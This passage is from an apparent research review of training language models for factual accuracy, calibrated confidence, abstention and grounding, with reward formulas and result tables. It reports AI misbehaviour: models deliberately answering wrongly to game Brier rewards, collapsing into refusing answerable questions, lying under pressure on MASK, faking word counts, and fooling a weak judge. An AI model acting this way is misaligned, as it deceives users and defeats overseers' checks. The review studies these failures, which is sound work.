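where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right, so the model gains by stating its confidence accurately. That term alone would have a perverse effect. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average with accurate confidence, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of zero, earns 1. The model could gain by getting worse at hard questions. Setting α above 1 removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues used 2.

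With this reward, the share of questions that met the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues estimated confidence by applying a simple linear function to the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

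Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep abstention as an action but change how strongly training reinforces it. They estimate the difficulty of a question from the group of sampled answers. If n_c answers are correct and n_w are wrong, the success rate among the attempts is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

and the abstentions should earn 1 − 2p̂ instead of 0. This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

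Putting this number directly into the reward would make training reinforce rare correct answers less, because GRPO scores every answer relative to its group. In the group with two wrong years, 1871 and one abstention, p̂ is a third, so the abstention would get a reward of 0.33 instead of 0. That raises the group's average and lowers the adjusted score of the correct answer from 1.51 to 1.35. TIAR avoids this by computing the usual GRPO scores first and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to the abstentions only. In the example, the abstention rises from 0.30 to 0.63 and the correct answer stays at 1.51.

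Under GRPO, an abstention with a fixed reward of 0 already scores above average when most attempts fail and below average when most succeed, so Pan and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that the fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR strengthens this effect but leaves the threshold for answering at 50%. It probably matters most when the model abstains in nearly every attempt in a group. If seven of eight attempts are abstentions and the eighth is correct, TIAR takes a full point off each abstention, which might help prevent a collapse into abstaining on questions the model can answer.

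The measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should often decline, such as those with false premises or missing information. They scored abstention with F1, which falls when a model refuses too much or too little. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 subsets. Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but they count ties and categories where TIAR led with only one of the two models. TIAR had the best score outright in three of the twelve combinations of model and category and tied for it in two. Many of the margins were below one point, each result comes from a single training run, and the automatic judge agrees with people only about 82% of the time.

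### Inside models that answer when they shouldn't

All of these methods assume that a model has some internal signal of when it should abstain, which training can strengthen. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for that signal in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers measured whether each model leaned toward answering or refusing just before it wrote its first token. They subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin a refusal from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do in about 98% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between the two, but it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

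Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce this inclination. They put an adjustable gate on each attention head and feed-forward block, and tuned all the gates together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In the typical model, about 5% of components mattered, meaning that the tuning kept their gates open or closed even under pressure in the opposite direction. Components that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the inclination that has already built up.

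Interventions support this account. When the components that favor abstaining were moderately amplified, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but refused more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%). Extremely amplifying the components that favor answering nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but doing the same to the abstaining components never eliminated answers to unanswerable ones.

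A small classifier that reads these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. It wrongly refused 13% of answerable questions, while the models refused 32%. The models therefore already contain some information about when to abstain that they don't use, which may be why TruthRL could gain so much from a simple reward.

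Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that were unanswerable from the information available, such as reading questions whose passage lacks the answer. They didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as Varnesse's birth year, and a model's internal signal for such errors may be weaker. They also didn't compare models before and after abstention training, so it is still unclear whether methods like TruthRL strengthen the late components, weaken the early ones or do something else.

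## Training a model to state its confidence and report its beliefs

A model that abstains withholds most of what it could tell its user. Suppose a model gives 1871 a 60% chance of being Varnesse's birth year and 1874 a 25% chance. If it reports both years with their chances, a museum curator knows which two registers to check first, which she wouldn't know if it answered "I don't know". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor, who can choose a treatment more sensibly if the model names a likely condition and gives it a 60% chance than if it declines to name one.

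Rewards for abstaining also set one level of caution for every user. After training with TruthRL's penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whether the user is writing a museum label or playing a pub quiz. If the model instead states the probability that its answer is correct, each user can choose their own threshold for relying on it.

### Scoring a stated probability

To train a model to state probabilities, a developer needs a reward that the model can't raise by exaggerating or understating its confidence. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and c the confidence that the model states. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no value of c earns more than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other value earns less.

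The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score, and its average is

$$-\big[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\big] = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on c. The first is zero when c = p and negative otherwise, so the best policy is to report the true probability. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average by stating 60% confidence, 0.25 by stating 50%, 0.33 by stating 90%, and 0.40 by stating 100%.

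Some rewards that look sensible teach a model to overstate its confidence. If the loss were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.40 by claiming certainty. It would therefore learn to claim certainty whenever it thought its answer was probably right.

The other common proper scoring rule is logarithmic. It gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 under the Brier score.

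### Wrong on purpose

The term p(1 − p) is zero for a question the model always gets wrong, so a model can get a perfect Brier reward by deliberately answering incorrectly and stating zero confidence. Che and colleagues' bonus for correct answers guards against this.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out what size the bonus should be. They require that when a model reports its confidence accurately, its average reward always rises with its chance of being right, p. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses k times the Brier score. Its average reward is then p − kp(1 − p). With k at 1, this is p², which always rises. With k at 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by failing on purpose. The bonus that Che and colleagues used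 is equivalent to a k of ½, which meets the requirement.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with rewards on both sides of this line. The table shows the share of correct answers on two datasets. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied sources, two of which the researchers removed at random, and DeepMath contains mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
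|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

With k at 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if it was giving up where it was least sure. By the end of training, such a model sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on another mathematics dataset, and Tan and colleagues leave open when the incentive has this effect. A model trained with a reward that passed all their theoretical tests still got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right.

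Tan and colleagues also found that the choice of proper reward affects whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes a confidence 20 points too high as much as one 20 points too low, but other proper rules penalize one direction more than the other. Across a family of such rules, models generally became less overconfident in the order the theory predicted. Training for correctness alone left them the most overconfident.

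They also connect these rewards to the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues. A model could be asked the same question under every possible confidence target t and answer only where t is below its stated confidence. If the points at each target are weighted by 2(1 − t), they add up to exactly the k = 1 reward. Training a model to state its confidence is therefore like training it on every confidence target at once.

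### One model for every threshold

Another way to offer different levels of caution is to put the target in the prompt and have the model decide whether to answer. This worked poorly in *Honesty over Accuracy* and in an earlier method called Explicit Risk Thresholding, in which the rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to two flaws in the training setup.

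The first flaw is that GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a problem that Che and colleagues also point out. After this division, the size of the penalty affects the rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, so the model got almost no signal that depended on the target. The second flaw is that the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as the target t approaches 1. Without the division, questions with high targets dominate training.

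Their method, RLEC, drops the division and multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same factor:

$$R = \begin{cases}(1-t)^b & \text{if right}\\ -t\,(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{if wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains}\end{cases}$$

The factor is positive, so the model should still answer whenever its chance of being right is above t. At a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when b is 0. When b is 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model barely distinguished between targets.

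This explanation doesn't fully cover *Honesty over Accuracy*, which used a version of GRPO that already left out the division. The paper's large penalties may have been the problem.

He and colleagues trained base versions of Qwen3 on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from the modified HotpotQA, with random accuracy targets up to 90%. They tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, about nine points short of the highest target. With TruthRL, Explicit Risk Thresholding or an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, changing the target had hardly any effect.

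The table also includes RLCR, an earlier method by Damani and colleagues that uses the k = 1 reward to train a model to state its confidence as a number. For RLCR, the researchers counted an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the target t. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%.

| | Right when always answering | Average shortfall from the target | Score |
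|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, right-or-wrong reward | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, right-or-wrong reward | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

Neither method lowered the models' accuracy by more than a point. But these averages pool all the questions, and the results are much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts. On that set, the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model fell short of the target by 37 points on average, the same as the model with the right-or-wrong reward. The RLEC model abstained more often, but roughly nine in ten of its remaining answers were wrong. It scored −0.132, while a model that said "I don't know" to everything would have scored 0. He and colleagues note that errors on such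 questions tend to reflect missing knowledge. Missing knowledge explains why the answers are wrong, but not why the model still gives them when the user asks for 90% accuracy. A question about Varnesse is of this kind, so RLEC is probably not much help with it yet.

RLEC did better on competition mathematics, where it responded to changes in the target as small as one percentage point and generally met the target. RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of ten points, so it offered fewer settings. When the two methods answered the same share of questions, they made about the same number of errors. RLEC's advantage is that the model makes the decision itself and can be more cautious. But it returns only an answer or a refusal, so the curator would have to repeat her question with several targets to learn how sure the model is about 1871.

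### Confidence inside long answers

A biography contains many claims, each with its own chance of being true, so a single confidence score can't cover them all. Band and colleagues wanted a model to express these chances in the text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an older model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one that stated a confidence level for each claim based on how often it appeared. If nine out of ten samples named the same band, the merged paragraph expressed about 90% confidence in that answer. The model then learned to write such paragraphs directly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

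In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the researchers turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Using only that paragraph, a separate "reader" model assigned probabilities to answers to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This avoids the incentive to fail on purpose, because a paragraph that leads the reader to put all its probability on a wrong answer earns the worst possible reward.

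Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after forecasts are grouped by confidence. On trivia questions, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning for correctness alone had 63.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.367. The new method reached 64.7% and 0.108. With human readers, the errors were 0.404 and 0.116. The baseline's error is large mainly because its paragraphs contain no hedges, so readers take every answer as certain and the error equals the share of wrong answers. The fairer comparison is with the model after the first stage, which had an error of 0.166.

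The method also worked on biographies, which weren't part of the training. The share of correct claims was 46.8%, compared with 39.9% for the baseline. Band and colleagues didn't expect this gain and attribute it partly to the model making less precise claims. One sample biography hedges almost every fact about a Formula One designer, then says with certainty that he had a "profound impact" on the sport.

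Later work has made stated confidence easier to use. LoGU (2025) uses DPO to train models to flag uncertain claims in words. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, so that a program could, for instance, delete every sentence below 7. A fact-checker rates each sentence, and a logarithmic reward compares the rating with the model's number. The reward penalizes a false sentence only if the model gave it a high number.

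On biographies by Llama 3 8B, LoVeC had a better Brier score (0.10) than LUQ (0.20), an earlier method that samples several answers and measures their agreement. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster. On a more general set of topics, asking the untrained model for its confidence gave a Brier score of 0.11, better than LUQ's 0.15, although the stated confidence was barely related to which sentences were true. A model can look well calibrated by always stating its average accuracy, so researchers also have to check that its confidence separates true claims from false ones, as LoVeC's did.

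In principle, LoVeC's reward has the flaw that Tan and colleagues describe, because an obviously false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum score. But Zhang and colleagues found that the answers did not become shorter or less accurate, perhaps because the training also rewarded informative answers.

### What a model believes and what it states

All of these rewards compare a model's output with the facts. Honesty instead depends on whether the model's statements match its beliefs, which the MASK benchmark tests.

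MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private so that its developers can detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. Each example uses a statement with a blank, such as "Varnesse was born in ___". The model first answers three neutral prompts about the statement. For yes-or-no statements, it also answers two indirect questions. If its answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief and can't be marked as lying. A separate prompt then gives it a reason to state something else. In the Varnesse example, a language model extracts the year from each response, and a program compares the years. On 150 examples that the researchers labeled by hand, the automatic results matched their labels 86% of the time.

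*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure:

- a situation that tempts the model to misreport a widely documented fact
- private facts in the system prompt, with encouragement to tell the user something else
- a follow-up question about a falsehood that the model has already told
- a task that invites made-up or manipulated statistics
- a half-finished draft that contains falsehoods for the model to continue
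- a direct request for disinformation

Of ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the cases that were neither lies nor openly honest, the model evaded the question or had no clear belief. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time. Most of these falsehoods were not hallucinations, because the model could identify them once the pressure was gone.

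Some MASK prompts ask the model to write something false for other people to read, such as a press statement. MASK counts doing so as lying, though it could also be called obedience, since the user who asked isn't deceived. The score also counts a model with no consistent belief as not lying. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, so they look more honest than they are. This may explain part of the finding that honesty falls as models grow while accuracy rises.

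Simple remedies helped only partly. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 points, and training that shifts the models' internal representations towards honesty raised the same scores by 7 and 13 points.

Factual accuracy training mostly leaves this problem alone, because a verifier compares a statement with evidence, not with the model's belief. If a model believes Varnesse was born in 1874 because of a misprint, the verifier rewards it for writing the correct year, 1871, in a sales listing to please the dealer, and penalizes it for honestly telling the museum 1874. When the model's belief is correct, a lie is also false, so a factuality reward would discourage lying, but only if the training included situations that tempt the model to lie. Requests for biographies don't, so training on them could make a model's beliefs and neutral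 answers more accurate without making it less willing to write a false press release. Similarly, a model that accurately states 60% confidence when answering a trivia question could still claim 95% in a sales pitch.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty directly. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called the confession. The confession must list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

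A separate reward model scores the confession only on how complete and accurate it is. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut. In RLHF, a single reward covers every aspect of the answer, so an admission of failure could easily lower it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence as if it had counted, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the length requirement.

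OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke rule-breaking, cheating and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about one in eleven if the model broke instructions in half of cases, and almost half if it did so in 10% of cases.

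A second experiment gives stronger evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to reward both answers and confessions. The answers became worse while the judge scored them higher, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that can pass the judge. This may not hold for more capable models or much longer training, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

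Confessions help people find bad answers that the model can recognize, but don't prevent those answers. Most of the failures that the model didn't confess came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes it hadn't noticed. It could confess to guessing Varnesse's birth year, but if it believed the misprinted 1874, its confession would be honest and wouldn't reveal the error.

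## Training a model to answer from sources

A model that learned Varnesse's birth year as 1874, a misprint, could still answer correctly by looking her up, so developers also train models to find documents and answer from them.

Such a model can contradict the facts, which is a failure of factuality, or the document it was given, which is a failure of grounding. For example, a user might supply an obituary that says Varnesse died in 1940 "aged 66", an error from the same misprint. If the model's summary says "aged 69", it is factually correct but contradicts its source.

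Contradictions with a document are much easier to catch. The verifier already has all the evidence and doesn't need to search. A claim that the document doesn't back is unsupported, whereas a failed search of the open web is much weaker evidence that a claim lacks support. But a check against the document can't detect an error in the document. If the document gives a person's age as 66 when the correct age is 69, a model trained only to match its sources would be rewarded for answering 66 and penalized for answering 69.

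### Quotes that raters can check

The idea of rewarding quoted evidence came from RLHF, where raters can't judge facts they don't know. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it collect supporting passages for each answer, so that people comparing two answers could judge accuracy without doing their own research. People preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which could only quote text that appeared word for word in its source. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. Answers passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions, and on 90% of the remaining questions when the system declined to answer the third where its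 confidence was lowest.

Menick and colleagues also warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". GopherCite trusted whatever pages Google returned.

### Summaries

Newer methods mostly replace the human raters with programs. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Existing metrics for checking a summary against its source are unreliable, so they used two and kept only the cases where both agreed:

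1. The model writes two nearly identical summaries of a document. One is the best result of beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at every step. The other is beam search's runner-up, or the text the model gets by always picking the most probable next token.
2. Two metrics compare each summary with the document. SBERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and SummaC uses a model that judges whether one text implies another.
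3. If the metrics disagree about which summary is better, the pair is dropped. This removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

Turning the scores into a better-or-worse verdict avoids having to weigh two metrics with different scales. Using near-identical summaries serves the same purpose as the length rule Chen and colleagues used for DPO, since the model can't learn a difference in style if there isn't one. Ye and colleagues also tried pairing beam search with random sampling, which gives much less similar summaries. With those pairs, BART, a small summarization model from before the chatbot era, gained about 10 points on news articles instead of 25.

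The table shows AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency that played no part in the training.

| | News, before | News, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, ordinary RLHF | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 |

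RLHF on general human preferences made all three models trained with it less consistent with their sources, while the new method made every model more consistent. The two older models improved a lot, but the two newer ones gained less than three points. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model gained least because the metrics score only its final summary and miss errors in its reasoning.

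The agreement filter also matters less than they suggest. Compared with using both metrics and keeping the conflicting labels, the filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five. AlignScore and SummaC both measure whether the source implies the summary, so AlignScore may share some of SummaC's mistakes.

GPT-4o-mini, judging overall quality, preferred the new summaries to the RLHF model's in only 39% to 43% of comparisons, mainly because the new ones left out details. If two summaries of the Varnesse obituary differ only in her age, both metrics will probably score the one with the false "aged 66" higher.

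### Short answers from supplied passages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, a paper from October 2026, train models to answer short questions from five Wikipedia passages or to reply "I don't know". They start from TruthRL's rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and change two things. A wrong answer now loses more if the model was confident, and the reward for abstaining depends on how well the model's other attempts at the question went:

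$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.5\,(1-c)^2 & \text{if right}\\ -1 - 0.5\,c^2 & \text{if wrong}\\ 0.5\,(2q-1) & \text{if the model abstains}\end{cases}$$

Here c is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, a measure of confidence that the user never sees. A wrong answer of 1874 loses 1.41 points at 90% confidence and 1.08 at 40%. Even a wrong answer with zero confidence loses a full point, so the model has no incentive to fail on purpose.

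The other new quantity, q, is the probability that the model gets this question right less than half the time when it tries. The calculation starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the right and wrong answers in the group. The group of 1874, 1869, 1871 and "I don't know" has one right answer and two wrong ones, so q is 0.69 and abstaining earns a reward of 0.19. Ten right answers and twenty wrong ones give the same success rate but stronger evidence, so q is 0.96 and abstaining earns 0.46. TIAR, which also adapts the credit for abstaining, would add 0.33 in both cases. Training uses 32 attempts per question, so the estimate is usually fairly good.

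If the model abstains on every attempt in the group, q is 0.5 and every attempt earns zero. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so this reward can't correct a model that has come to abstain on a question every time.

The table gives averages over three question sets, calculated from the published scores. The first row is the starting model, instructed to answer only when confident.

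| | Llama 3 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

On Qwen, CalibraRL got more questions right than TruthRL and fewer wrong. On Llama, it got about six fewer right per hundred questions and about six fewer wrong, which is an improvement only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Each of the two changes to the reward, used alone, gave most of the improvement in the accuracy of attempted answers.

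Zhang and colleagues also report that the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank by 31%, measured only on the questions the model answered. The starting models were overconfident, so abstaining on more hard questions would narrow the gap even if confidence on the rest didn't change. The gap is still large, at about 34 points on HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

CalibraRL's reward compares answers with a stored correct answer, while Ye and colleagues' metrics compare summaries with the source. If all five passages repeated the misprint, CalibraRL would penalize a model that copied 1874 and reward one that recalled 1871 from memory. It therefore trains models to answer correctly but does not check whether their answers came from the passages.

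### Agents that search for themselves

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues argue that the usual reward for such agents, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, teaches them to make something up when the search fails. Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), keeps those two values and adds a reward for refusing to answer, which varies by question.

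Before this training, they run a version of the agent that never refuses on every training question and record its success rate, p. The basic reward for refusing is

$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent finds Varnesse's birth year in 20% of its attempts. With γ at 1, refusing earns 0.80. With γ at 0.2, the value that worked best, it earns 0.28. An agent that has found her birth record should still answer, because it will almost certainly earn 1, while an agent that has found nothing does better by refusing. Lower values of γ make refusing less attractive, which offsets the fact that refusing is much less work than searching.

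The method also guards against collapse. The success rates imply an expected refusal rate for each batch of questions, and the reward for refusing falls if the agent refuses more often than that and rises if it refuses less often. If the expected rate is 25% and the agent refuses half the time, the reward for refusing the Varnesse question drops from 0.28 to −0.15, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. It would drop to −1 if the agent refused everything. A running average keeps one unusual batch from changing the reward much.

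While the reward for refusing is negative, the agent gets more reward by guessing, even on questions it can't answer, so the penalty temporarily encourages the guessing that the method is meant to remove.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions that each require several facts to answer, and gave it a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. Before this training, the agents in the table learned to imitate a stronger model's successful searches.

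| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct answers by about two points. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers but lowered the share of correct ones by over six points. The gap between the two methods is much smaller at more cautious settings.

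The adaptive reward made a bigger difference for agents that skipped the imitation stage. A fixed reward of only 0.05 led them to refuse 99.9% of questions, while AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 kept refusals at about 25%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, the remedy that Shi and colleagues used for mathematics, had unpredictable effects. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, agents refused 52% of the test questions if they had skipped the imitation stage and 2% if they had not.

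AWA-RL rewards good citations as well as correct answers. The agent must cite the documents behind its answer, and a language model judges whether those documents contain every fact the answer needs. This citation score has a weight of 3, compared with 2 for correctness, and a small penalty for irrelevant citations discourages the agent from citing everything it found. Rewarding grounding this heavily may also have improved the agent's searching.

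The tests cover only one fairly small model. Zhang and colleagues also removed training questions that the agent never got right, reasoning that these teach it little. But when refusing is rewarded, those questions are the clearest cases for learning to refuse. They also acknowledge that the agent will refuse most often on topics where it does badly, which tend to be poorly documented people and cultures. Varnesse is likely to be one of them.

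### GPT-5 with and without browsing

According to the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, OpenAI sought to reduce hallucinations by training the models to browse effectively for up-to-date information and to make fewer errors when they rely on their own knowledge. ChatGPT can browse by default, but many requests from developers' own software don't involve browsing.

Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the share of false claims in long answers. The questions came from LongFact, which covers general concepts and specific objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which covers biographies. OpenAI's o3 model used the web to grade the answers.

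| | Concepts, browsing | Concepts, no browsing | Objects, browsing | Objects, no browsing | Biographies, browsing | Biographies, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | – | 0.8% | – | 1.3% | – | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.9% | – | 1.1% | – | 5.6% |

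Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7%. It did little for general concepts, which the models mostly know already, and o4-mini made slightly more errors with browsing. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had a lower error rate than o3 with browsing, so changes to the model can matter as much as web access.

It's hard to tell how much of this is due to factuality training, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models. Part of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking may be a recovery of accuracy that earlier reasoning models had lost, since GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, had an error rate of only 5.6% on biographies without browsing. GPT-4o's direct successor, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on objects and biographies. Small differences may not mean much, since OpenAI's *Introducing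 GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5's error rate on biographies without browsing as 2.8%, about a point lower than in the system card.

The error rates alone don't show whether a model became more accurate or just said less. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* helps distinguish the two because it also counts the correct claims in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use.

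| | Claims with errors | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the number of incorrect claims per answer fell from about 1.1 to 0.3, while the number of correct claims fell by only half a claim. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, incorrect claims fell by less, and correct claims fell by nearly one per answer.

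Agreement with supplied documents hardly changed over the same period. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, the AI company Vectara measured a grounded hallucination rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. Rates this low leave little room for improvement, but the result fits the idea that the two faults are separate.

### When to look things up

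A model can search instead of relying on memory when it can find a reliable source. Academic citations are a good example, because a database lookup can find most papers. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, an excerpt from a *Nature* article, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, about half as many as GPT-4o.

A model can still answer incorrectly when it has the documents. In the CalibraRL study, the models were given five passages for every question and told to abstain when unsure, but they still got about a third of the questions wrong. The passages may not have contained the answer, or the models may have misread them. Either way, a model has to judge whether it has enough evidence.

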